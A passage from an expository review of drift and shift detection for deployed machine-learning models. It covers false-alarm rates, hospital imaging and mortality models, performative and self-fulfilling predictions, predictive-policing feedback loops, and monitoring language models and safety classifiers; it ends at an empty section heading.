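Nguyen and colleagues' results don't clearly support their description of CALD as the only detector in their comparison that did well on a majority of both harmful and harmless shifts. GradOrth raised an alarm on at least 95% of batches for four of the seven harmful shifts, and raised no alarm on at least 77% of batches for four of the seven harmless ones. CALD on TabPFN reached that 77% on only three harmless shifts. CALD also had an advantage because its learning rate was chosen partly with data known to have shifted, although a fixed rate gave similar results on average.

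None of these rates applies to concept drift, label shift without other changes, or engineering errors, which Nguyen and colleagues exclude.

### Changes in features that never reach the output

Networks can produce harmless changes of their own. A classifier may compute a thousand features and combine them into a few outputs, so many changes in the features cancel out. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used this to construct a shift that cannot affect predictions. They took two public chest X-ray classifiers, each with 1,024 features, h, and 18 raw output scores, z:

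z = W · h + b

The last layer computes the scores W · h + b from an image's features h, where W contains the layer's weights and b its constants. Adding a vector v with W · v = 0 to the features of every image leaves the scores unchanged, because W · (h + v) + b = W · h + b. In an experiment with six versions of this shift, a kernel test on the features raised an alarm at all six, and a kernel test on the scores raised none.

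The test on the features also missed four harmful shifts that the test on the scores caught. Using two further networks, Badea and colleagues made the smallest change to the features that would raise all the scores by a constant. The missed shifts were the four larger changes, which made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, for example by blurring, rotating or darkening them. With 200 images in each sample, the test on features raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on scores in 52%. On unaltered images, both raised one in only 3% to 7% of cases. The 97% includes alarms at both harmful and harmless alterations, so it does not show that testing features is better. The experiments used only artificial shifts, and the first two classifiers fell short of the minimum accuracy that Badea and colleagues had set in advance.

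### Alarms and later outcomes in hospitals

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system. Their classifier covered 14 findings. A kernel test on image features and the classifier's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, though with a delay. During this shift, the classifier's average AUROC (the chance that a patient with a finding gets a higher score than a patient without it) hardly changed.

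If harm means a fall in AUROC, the detector flagged a harmless shift. But COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so AUROC could not measure whether the classifier recognized the new disease. An average over 14 findings can also hide a decline in one of them. And the labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports. Kore and colleagues point out that this software may also become less accurate after a shift.

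Labels from specialists can also mislead if the sample is out of date. In an example adapted from theirs, a hospital reviews 90 men and 10 women each month because that used to be its patient mix. The model is wrong for 10% of the men and 30% of the women, so the measured error is 12%. If 90% of patients are now women, the true error is 28%, but the monthly review still shows 12%. An alarm about the inputs would be justified, but it would look false because the measured accuracy had not changed.

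Kore and colleagues also simulated changes in the mix of patients. With 500 images per period, they never detected an increase in the share of men. With 4,000, they detected it only after replacing 40% of an ordinary sample with images of men. If half the patients were men to begin with, that would raise their share to 70%. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

The test's sensitivity varied between groups. It detected a rise in the share of patients aged 18 to 35 from 6% to about 11%, but the share of patients over 65 had to rise from 62% to about 73% before the test detected it. This fits the retina study by Koch and colleagues, where shifts towards rare groups were easier to detect. However, Kore and colleagues found that an increase in the share of inpatients was easier to detect than an increase in the share of outpatients, even though inpatients were the larger group.

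In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) compared alarms with outcomes for a model that predicts whether a patient will die within two weeks. They used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto-area hospitals and ran a kernel test on the model's outputs. The test raised an alarm when one hospital changed how often it ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure. For patients with nervous system diseases, the model's AUROC fell by 26 percentage points.

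The shift detector raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. Subasri and colleagues write that the switch "did not result in a data shift", but the lack of an alarm from a detector that tests the model's outputs can't establish this. The detector also raised no alarm when they compared the whole pandemic with the period before it, although 14-day windows revealed a shift in April 2020.

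In these results, some alarms coincided with serious harm. The results don't provide a miss rate, because Subasri and colleagues report performance losses only for the shifts their test detected. The size of the losses in small groups is also uncertain, because the margins of error come from training the model five times and leave out chance differences between patients.

In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) examined a Boston hospital's records from 2008 to 2019. They grouped the years once by how similar their data were and once by how well models trained on them performed. Both groupings separated the years before a switch to new disease codes from the years after it, and the agreement between the groupings was statistically significant. But that agreement depends mostly on the one switch, so it can't show how often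 a change in data predicts a change in performance. Part of the analysis also requires knowing which patients died.

### Harm without a clear alarm

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a change that gradually reduced a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, from 78% to below 70%. Tests on the three most influential features found no significant difference. A monitor that compared all 22 features raised occasional alarms, but it had also raised them before the change began, and the alarms did not correspond to the size of the change.

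A detector with immediate labels raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When the labels arrived a week late, the alarm also came a week late, after the simulated change had progressed by about four more steps.

Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, developed CDSeer, a detector for settings where experts can label a few inputs. Working with Ericsson, they ruled out detectors that use no labels because these miss concept drift when the inputs stay the same. Experts label at most about 1% of recent inputs, and CDSeer uses those labels to train a second model. It raises an alarm if the second model's disagreement with the monitored model increases. STUDD also compares two models, but its student learns only from the teacher's predictions. CDSeer's second model receives new labels, so after concept drift it can learn the new relation between inputs and labels and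 begin to disagree with the monitored model.

On a dataset from Ericsson, Pham and colleagues report that CDSeer had 57.1% better precision than an earlier method that uses some labels, while using 99% fewer labels. An operator would also need to know the earlier method's precision to work out how many of CDSeer's alarms would be false.

### Alarms when nothing has changed

A monitor that tests 50 independent features every day, each at the 5% level, will raise at least one alarm on 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% of days even when nothing has shifted. A Bonferroni correction reduces this to about 5% of days, or 18 days a year. A company with 100 models, each monitored this way, would still get about five false alarms a day.

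Most of these alarms will be false if harm is rare. Suppose the inputs have shifted harmfully on 10 of 1,000 days and not at all on the others. The uncorrected monitor would raise an alarm on almost all of the 10 bad days and about 914 of the others, so only about 1% of its alarms would be justified. If the corrected monitor has 90% power, it would raise an alarm on 9 bad days and about 50 others, so about 15% of its alarms would be justified. People who check a hundred alarms to find one problem may start to ignore them. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) calls this alarm fatigue.

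Singh measured false alarms by drawing daily batches at random from Adult Income, so the data never really changed. The monitor calculated the population stability index (PSI) for 14 features, with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2. Over 30 days, averaged across five repetitions, it raised alarms as follows:

| Inputs per day | Days with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
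| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0 |

The result for 50 inputs is expected. By the chi-squared approximation, chance alone pushes the PSI of a feature with ten equally common bins above 0.2 in about 35% of batches of that size, so with 14 such features, at least one will exceed the threshold nearly every day. For 100 inputs, however, the approximation predicts alarms on only about 22% of days, far fewer than Singh found. Rare values may explain the difference, because the logarithm in the PSI formula becomes very large when a bin is empty in the new batch. The number of inputs needed to avoid false alarms therefore depends on the features as well as the threshold.

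Singh's conclusions about the Bonferroni correction are unreliable. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the results with and without it are identical for all three tests at all ten batch sizes. The corrected significance level is also wrong, since 0.05/14 is about 0.0036, not 0.007.

Even the uncorrected results look suspicious. With 14 independent features at the 5% level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests should have raised an alarm on about half of the days, but they did so on about 1%. Perhaps the software also corrected for the number of features in the runs reported as uncorrected. If so, the tests' low false-alarm rate does not apply to a monitor without a correction.

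### Why the rates differ between studies

Maximum mean discrepancy can look oversensitive in one study and useless in another. On the Adult Income dataset, it raised an alarm on every shifted batch in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, but never when Singh shifted ages by up to 20 years. Singh changed only one of 14 features. If the features kept their original units, sums of money in the thousands would have dominated the distances between people, and a 20-year age difference would have barely affected the kernel's value. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the separate features raised an alarm on 90% of the days with the largest shift.

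Larger batches make it easier to detect every kind of shift, including harmless ones. Suppose the share of customers who pay by phone rises from 10% to 12%, which doesn't affect a fraud model. A test on 100 payments would detect the rise only about one time in ten, while a test on 10,000 would almost always detect it. Rabanser and colleagues used up to 10,000 images, which helps explain how they detected a harmless difference in the shape of handwritten sixes.

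The results depend just as much on how harm is defined. The limit of 4.8 points used by Nguyen and colleagues comes from Hoeffding's inequality and reflects how precisely they could measure accuracy with 1,280 inputs, not how much accuracy a user can tolerate losing. For an operator who tolerates a loss of only 2 points, four of the seven "harmless" shifts would be harmful. On average, the test on class scores would then raise an alarm at harmful shifts 73% of the time instead of 88%, and raise no alarm at harmless ones 38% of the time instead of 47%. CALD on TabICL would detect harmful shifts 78% of the time instead of 95%.

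A shift can also be harmful by one measure and beneficial by another. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC for younger patients rose by 7 percentage points, but its area under the precision–recall curve, which depends more on the share of flagged patients who die, fell by 26 points.

Badea and colleagues found that the best unlabeled warning signal also depends on the performance measure. They used each signal to predict how much altering the X-rays would harm performance. For the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, the best signal was the change in the average predicted probabilities. Its error was less than half that of always guessing the average harm. For AUROC, the same signal's error was 63% larger than that of guessing the average. The kernel test on features did best for AUROC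 but no better than guessing the average for the Brier score.

Scoring rules can also favor a detector that raises too many alarms. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt counted an alarm as correct for any simulated shift, harmful or not, and included only one case without a shift for every ten types of shift. A detector that always raised an alarm would have been right about 91% of the time, compared with 54% for their tests on class scores and 69% for their tests on raw features, both with 1,000 inputs.

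Their way of combining repeated tests could have the opposite effect. They averaged the p-values of five runs and counted a shift as detected if the average was below the chosen level. If four runs gave a p-value of 0.1% and the fifth gave 30%, the average would be about 6%, which would count as a miss at the 5% level even though four of the five runs would have detected the shift on their own.

A bank can measure how often its detector misses harmful shifts and flags harmless ones by replaying old payments whose labels have since arrived, using its normal batch size and its own tolerance for lost accuracy. However, two years of monthly batches may include only three harmful shifts. If the detector caught all three, and they were typical of harmful shifts, the bank could conclude with 95% confidence only that the detector catches at least 37% of harmful shifts.

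## Drift caused by the model's own predictions

A bank that replays old payments treats their labels as facts that its model did not influence. But people act on predictions, and their actions can change the outcome. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and a doctor treats her because of it, she may stay well. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences its own target. Its examples include traffic forecasts, which change traffic, and credit scores. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

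### An alert that seems worse because it works

Suppose a hospital's model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Without further treatment, 40% of the flagged patients and 2% of the others would deteriorate. Doctors treat everyone the model flags, and the treatment halves their risk.

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 400 | 200 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 180 | 180 |
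| Precision of the alert | 40% | 20% |
| AUROC of the alert | 81% | 72% |

The model makes its predictions before treatment begins, so its inputs are the same as before. But the risk for a given input x has changed. If t(x) is the probability of treatment, r₀(x) the risk without it and r₁(x) the risk with it, then

P(deteriorates | x) = (1 − t(x)) · r₀(x) + t(x) · r₁(x)

Because of the alert, doctors went from treating none of the flagged patients (t = 0) to treating all of them (t = 1). This is pure concept drift, because treatment changes the patients' outcomes but not the inputs the model has already scored. A monitor without labels therefore raises an alarm no more often than if the doctors had treated nobody. If the model scores the same patients every hour, the monitor could detect a shift later, because treatment can change their blood pressure or lab results.

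Labels do reveal the drop in precision, but it can easily be misread because the 200 patients whom the treatment saved now count as false alarms. Precision would also have fallen to 20% if the untreated risk had halved and the treatment had done nothing, so the outcomes alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. A steady precision of 40% wouldn't be reassuring either, since it could mean that doctors ignore the alert or that the treatment doesn't work.

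The hospital may then retrain the model on the new data, in which only 20% of these patients deteriorate. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk exceeds 30%, they stop treating this group, and 400 deteriorate again. After the next retraining, the model flags them once more, so the number who deteriorate alternates between 200 and 400.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Ordinary training assumes that this distribution is the same for every θ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

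PR(θ) = average of loss(x, y; θ), with (x, y) drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss of all models on the data that it produces itself:

θ_stable = the θ that minimizes the average of loss(x, y; θ), with (x, y) drawn from D(θ_stable)

A model is stable if retraining it on new data gives the same model again. The hospital's alert has no stable version, because a prediction of 40% leads to a risk of 20% and a prediction of 20% leads to a risk of 40%. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

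Another of their examples, a biased coin, does converge. It is recast here as a lender with invented figures. Half of the lender's customers have unstable incomes. If predictions had no effect, 70% of that half would pay late, as would 30% of the other half. But the lender raises interest rates for customers it expects to pay late. For every 10 percentage points that a prediction is above or below 50%, the actual late-payment rate rises or falls by 2 points.

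A prediction of 70% therefore produces a rate of 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which produces a rate of 74.8%, and further retraining moves both towards 75%. At 75%, the prediction matches the resulting rate, so the model is stable.

The optimal model predicts an 83% chance of late payment for these customers, but only 77% of them then pay late. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 versus 0.188) because exaggerated predictions make the outcomes easier to predict. Performative risk measures only prediction error, so lowering it can leave some customers worse off.

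Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the parameters, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ.
- The gradient of the loss changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data.
- Changing the parameters by some distance moves D(θ) by at most ε times that distance, and ε < γ/β. The shift in D(θ) is measured by how much probability has to move and how far.

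Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value. In the lender example, one fifth of the distance remains after each round. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. With finite samples, their theorem also requires ε < γ/(2β), and the number of examples needed per round grows exponentially with the number of features.

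A neural network's loss usually isn't strongly convex in its parameters, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the distribution depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. This makes sense because two networks that give the same predictions affect people in the same way. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also describes a method that adds a penalty to slow retraining and prevent large changes between versions.

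A stable model may be far from optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between stable and optimal models, but the bound grows with ε. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can even converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

Suppose instead that both halves of the lender's customers pay late 50% of the time when the lender predicts 50%, and that each 10-point increase in the prediction raises the real rate by 6 points. If the lender predicts 100% for one half and 0% for the other, the real rates are 80% and 20%, and the average squared error is 0.20. Repeated retraining changes the predictions to 80% and 20%, then 68% and 32%, and eventually 50% for everyone. This removes the difference between the halves, which existed only because the lender predicted it, and raises the error to 0.25, the highest possible here.

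### Predictions that make themselves come true

The hospital's alert makes its own predictions wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the opposite case, in which a model's predictions help make themselves true. In its example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and then treats only patients with a good prognosis, who are the ones with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would help.

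As a hypothetical example, take 500 patients with slow-growing tumors and 500 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60% survive six months with or without treatment. In the fast-growing group, 40% survive six months with treatment and 20% without it. The new policy therefore causes 100 more deaths within six months. Yet the model's AUROC rises from 60% to 71%, because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. The mix of tumors has not changed, so this too is pure concept drift.

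A check of the predicted probabilities would reveal that patients with a predicted survival of 40% now survive only 20% of the time. But the hospital's alert produced the same gap, from 40% to 20%, and there it was good news. One has to know what the outcome is and whom the hospital treated before. For a simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
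|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | everyone | harm | benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | nobody | benefit | harm |
| Patients at high risk | everyone | benefit | harm |
| Patients at high risk | nobody | harm | benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row and the alert in the last. The table assumes that a single yes-or-no feature determines the prediction, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that nothing except the treatment policy changes. If a new variant of the disease arrived at the same time as the model, the table could be wrong.

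Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model whose probabilities were correct before deployment stays correct only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where the treatment has no effect on the predicted outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, but it can be useful when a treatment has side effects. If radiotherapy had not affected the predicted outcome for the patients who no longer received it, the predictions would have stayed correct and those patients would have avoided its side effects.

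Self-fulfilling predictions can also leave no evidence that they were wrong. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss doctors who withdraw life support from comatose patients because they predict a poor outcome. Suppose they do this for 100 patients, ten of whom would have recovered. All 100 die, so the prediction seems to have been right every time. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that such predictions hinder learning even when they don't change the outcome. If all 100 patients would have died anyway, the doctors' records would look the same.

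A rule based on a model's predictions can also stay in use after those predictions have become wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that uses a model to decide who gets venovenous ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital denies ECMO to patients if the model predicts that their chance of survival is below 10%. If the machines later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital wouldn't find out, because it no longer gives them the treatment.

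### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some decisions hide an outcome without necessarily changing it. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. This is known as the selective labels problem. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the bank approves 700, and 35 of those default. Anywhere from none to all of the 300 rejected applicants might have defaulted, so the default rate among all applicants could be anything from 3.5% to 33.5%.

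The bank will notice the defaults if the model is too lenient with some group, but it may never find out if the model is too strict. For example, the model may predict that 30% of self-employed applicants will default when only 6% would. The bank rejects them all and never learns whether they would have repaid, so retraining on approved loans cannot correct the prediction. The rejection can also change what happens to the applicant. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, point out that being refused a loan may make bankruptcy more likely.

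The bank can test the model's prediction by approving 30 randomly chosen self-employed applicants. It should expect nine defaults if the model's predicted rate of 30% is right, and about two if the true rate is 6%. Four or fewer would be good evidence against the model, because that happens only 3% of the time when the rate is 30%. The test costs the bank a few bad loans, which also harm the borrowers who default.

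In policing, predictions affect where officers look for crime. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but by chance the police have recorded 55 crimes in district A and 45 in district B. A model predicts more crime in the district with more recorded crime, so the police send all patrols there and find ten crimes a week. After ten weeks, A has 155 recorded crimes and B still has 45. Every week the patrols find crime where the model predicted it, so the labels seem to confirm its predictions.

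*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why police return to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rate. It also finds that crimes reported by residents weaken this feedback but don't remove it. In the example, if residents of each district report five crimes a week, A's share of recorded crime approaches 75% instead of 100%, but the correct share is 50%. The paper also shows how to change the system's input data so that it learns the true rates. A simple correction in the example would be to count the crimes found per patrol, but that requires sending some patrols to B.

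In 2016, Lum and Isaac studied PredPol, a widely used program for predicting where crime will occur. According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), they showed that it identified predominantly Black neighborhoods as crime hotspots. New arrests there became training data, which led to still more policing.

Past crime records are inputs to such a model, so a shift detector may detect that recorded crime is moving towards A. But its output doesn't show whether crime itself has moved or only the patrols have. Perdomo and colleagues add that patrols may deter crime. In that case, the true rate in A could fall while the recorded rate rises.

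### Applicants who change their inputs

People can also respond to a model by changing the information it receives. For example, loan applicants may close credit lines before applying because they expect a better score. Researchers call this behavior strategic classification, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction. Unlike a treatment that follows the prediction, this behavior changes P(X), so a detector can pick up the change.

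Suppose 30% of applicants have many credit lines and a default rate of 20%, while the other 70% have few and a default rate of 5%. Half of the first group then close some of their lines before applying, but their finances are no better. The share of applicants with many lines falls from 30% to 15%, and a test on that feature can easily detect the change.

The default rate among applicants with few lines has also risen, from 5% to 7.6%, because riskier people have joined them. The detector can't pick up this rise. A bank that treated the alarm as a sign of covariate shift would expect the overall default rate to fall from 9.5% to 7.25%, but it stays at 9.5%. The bank's estimate would be right only if closing credit lines had lowered the newcomers' own default rate to 5%.

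Perdomo and colleagues simulated such behavior with credit records of 18,357 people. Applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, but doing so did not change their chance of default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when these features were hard to change and did not converge when they were easy to change. The theorem guaranteed convergence for only one of the settings they tried, so its condition is stricter than necessary in practice.

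### Hospital models that affect one another

A model's effect on patients can also spoil the data for other models. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues warned of this problem in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022). The group's 2023 simulation study used 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. The table gives the losses listed in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

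| Simulated use | Loss |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | 9–39% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a model that predicts death | 8–15% of the second model's specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at the same time | 1–28% of each model's effective accuracy |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. If the losses are relative, a specificity of 90% would fall to between 55% and 82% after one retraining. In the second case, doctors who act on kidney alerts save some patients who would have died. The records then show patients with early signs of kidney injury surviving, and a new model trained on those records underestimates how dangerous these signs are without treatment.

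The size of these losses depends on how well the simulated treatments worked and how often doctors acted on the alerts, so they don't predict the loss at a particular hospital. The same problem can also arise outside simulations. Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* lists possible performative effects among the difficulties of replacing version 3 with version 4, because family doctors could already see the old scores and act on them.

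With real data, it is hard to tell a successful alert from a poor model. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, had an AUROC of only 63% and missed two thirds of patients with sepsis when researchers tested it at a large academic center. In their 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a low AUROC in such a study could partly reflect a benefit to patients.

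However, the alert's success in preventing sepsis is unlikely to fully explain the missed cases. If the alert had prevented half of the sepsis cases it flagged, a model that appeared to miss two thirds of cases would really have missed half, which is still poor.

### Estimating the risk without treatment

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), which uses a hospital readmission model as its example, argues that average performance is not necessarily the best thing to monitor. When a model influences care, the operator has to decide which causal question the monitor should answer. The model behind the hospital's alert no longer predicts outcomes under current care, but it does predict the risk patients would face without treatment, and patients do better because of it, so the monitoring result depends on which of these the hospital checks. The choice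 of question also determines whether ordinary hospital records are enough or the hospital has to vary the treatment deliberately.

The least controversial step is to record which patients the model flagged, whether a doctor saw the alert and what treatment followed. Vaid recommends that health systems track everyone affected by predictions. Even before outcomes arrive, a hospital can use these records to notice when the model's old precision may no longer apply, for example because the share of flagged patients who receive treatment has jumped from 0% to 100%.

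With these records, the hospital could train only on patients whom the model didn't influence. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving influenced outcomes less weight, though this leaves less data to learn from. The remaining patients may also be unrepresentative. Suppose doctors treat mainly those flagged patients who have high lactate, a sign of poor circulation, and the treatment again halves the risk:

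| Lactate | Flagged patients | Treated | Treated who deteriorate | Untreated who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 540 | 135 (25%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 (12.5%) | 90 of 360 (25%) |
| All | 1,000 | 580 | 140 (24%) | 120 of 420 (29%) |

If the hospital simply drops the treated patients, it estimates an untreated risk of 29%, when the true figure is 40%. The treatment also seems to reduce the risk only from 29% to 24%. To correct this, the hospital can calculate the risk among untreated patients for each lactate level s and weight it by how common that level is among all flagged patients:

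untreated risk = Σₛ P(s) · P(deteriorates | s, untreated) = 0.6 · 50% + 0.4 · 25% = 40%

The estimate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, mostly because only 60 patients with high lactate went untreated. If doctors had treated all 600, the hospital would have had no data on their untreated risk. The method also assumes that doctors didn't choose whom to treat based on an unrecorded sign of risk, such as how ill a patient looked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under a specified treatment, but training these on ordinary records requires similar assumptions.

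With randomization, the hospital doesn't need to know why doctors treated some patients and not others. If it randomly withholds treatment from 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients, it can measure their untreated risk directly. But about 40 of those 100 will deteriorate, instead of 20 with treatment. Withholding treatment is hard to justify if doctors already know it works.

The hospital can also use gentler versions. It can hide the alert but let doctors treat any patient they are worried about, which measures the benefit of the alert instead of the untreated risk. Or, if it has only enough staff to treat 900 patients, it can choose by lottery among patients with similar needs.

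Gower-Winter and Krempl calculate how many cases a randomized comparison needs to show that predictions affect outcomes. They assign predictions at random and compare the results with a chi-squared test. If the outcome occurs at rates a and b in the two groups, the required size of each group at the 5% level is

N = 3.84 · (2(a + b) − (a + b)²) / (2(a − b)²)

For rates of 40% and 20%, the formula gives 41 patients per group. But a test of that size has only about an even chance of detecting the difference, and an 80% chance requires about 80 patients per group. For rates of 40% and 38%, the formula gives about 4,600 per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl run their test before training a model, so an operator can learn about the feedback before deployment. But they assume the effect is the same for everyone. If a prediction helped half of the patients and harmed the other half equally, the test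 would detect nothing. In a hospital, assigning predictions at random could also give doctors false information.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomized trial the best way to show that a model is safe to use. The hospital randomly chooses which doctors get access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. This tests whether the model helps patients, whatever happens to its precision.

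*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* objects that a conventional trial takes at least a year, by which time the model may be out of date. This is a real limitation, since a trial of last year's model may not apply to a version the hospital has since retrained. The paper also warns of severe confounding if the medical definition of the outcome changes during the trial, as the definition of sepsis did in 2016. This second objection is weaker, because the new definition would apply to both groups at the same time and the comparison between them would still be fair.

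## Monitoring language models and safety filters

A hospital's model receives the same types of measurement for every patient, so a monitor can test each type separately. A language model receives free text, which has no separate measurements to test, and two users seldom write exactly the same prompt. An operator has to turn prompts into numbers before comparing old ones with new ones.

### From prompts to numbers

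One way to represent prompts as numbers is to use a neural network to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. Another way is to run a safety classifier, which estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful, and keep its score. Monitoring systems then usually compare the embeddings or scores of the latest prompts, for example the last 100, with those from a reference period, using the same kinds of test as for other inputs.

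According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), industrial monitoring tools for language models have converged on Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests for continuous measures and the population stability index for categories. For embeddings, *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) implements several comparisons, including the distance between the average old and average new embeddings, maximum mean discrepancy, and changes in how many texts fall into each cluster.

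The distance between averages can miss a large change. If half of the prompts have −1 on some dimension and half have +1, and later all of them have 0, the average stays the same. Maximum mean discrepancy would detect it. Safety scores can also miss a switch from recipes to tax questions, because both kinds of prompt are harmless.

The choice of reference data also affects how often a detector raises false alarms. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations with LLM-Assisted Judgment* (2025) looks for the point where a conversation changes course. A detector that compared messages with a collection of normal ones flagged 93% of the 316 conversations that changed course and 35% of the 84 that didn't. When it used part of the same conversation as its reference, it flagged 99% of the conversations that didn't change course.

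### When the model or its embeddings change

An operator who rents a language model from a provider can't be sure the model stays the same. *The Dice Roll Method* cites research that found changes in ChatGPT's accuracy and style without any change in the version name. The operator can check for such changes by regularly sending the same set of prompts. If the answers change by more than their normal random variation, the model must have changed, because the prompts haven't.

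An update to the embedding model could set off a shift detector even if users wrote the same prompts as before, because the new embeddings would differ from the stored ones. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines safety classifiers that take embeddings as input and depend on those embeddings staying stable. It simulates updates by adding noise to the embeddings, moving them all in one direction or rotating them.

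The operator might respond by re-embedding the old prompts with the new model. The old and new prompts would then match, and the detector would stop raising alarms, but the classifier would still be fitted to the old embeddings. Running the classifier on the re-embedded old prompts would reveal the failure without new labels, since the correct labels for those prompts are already known.

### The same prompt with a new correct answer

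For a language model, concept drift means that the correct answer to a given prompt changes. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the world's most populous country, which used to be China and is now India. *OKBench* (2025) describes FreshQA as a test of 600 questions for which only the answers are updated each week. A detector that compared the questions from two different weeks would find no shift, because the questions are the same.

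Jiang and colleagues selected the time-sensitive questions from five well-known tests and searched the web for current answers. By July 2025, 24% to 37% of the old answers no longer matched in four of the tests, and 64% no longer matched in the fifth, BoolQ. The BoolQ figure is hard to believe because its questions are yes-or-no, so even random answers would disagree with the old ones only about half the time. Some of the mismatches are probably search errors, since reviewers judged only about 90% of a sample of retrieved answers to be accurate.

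Outdated answers also make an old labeled test unsafe to rely on. A frozen model that still answers "China" will get the same score every time the operator repeats the test. A model with newer knowledge can lose marks for correct answers. On 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer and the test counted it as wrong.

A new fact can become visible in the input if the system adds retrieved documents to the prompt. But outdated documents can make the answers worse. When Jiang and colleagues added BoolQ's old passages to the questions, Qwen2.5-7B went from matching current answers slightly more often to matching outdated ones more often, by 12 percentage points.

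A change in policy can change the correct label, just as a change in facts can. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled 50,000 posts from the platform Xiaohongshu under two versions of a policy on hostility between men and women, and 10,000 of the posts received a different label under the new version. A filter that had been right about every post under the old policy would be right about only 80% under the new one. This is pure concept drift, because the labels changed while the posts stayed the same. The test set was built to study policy changes, so we can't infer from it how many posts such a change usually affects.

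The system classifies a post by comparing it with similar posts in a library and counting their labels as votes. After a policy change, the platform can update the library without having to retrain any model. The information about the new policy still comes from labels.

A platform can also include the policy's text in the model's input, which makes the change visible but doesn't guarantee correct decisions. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that existing image filters often recognized risky content but didn't reliably follow a changed rule.

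### Alarms from four safety classifiers

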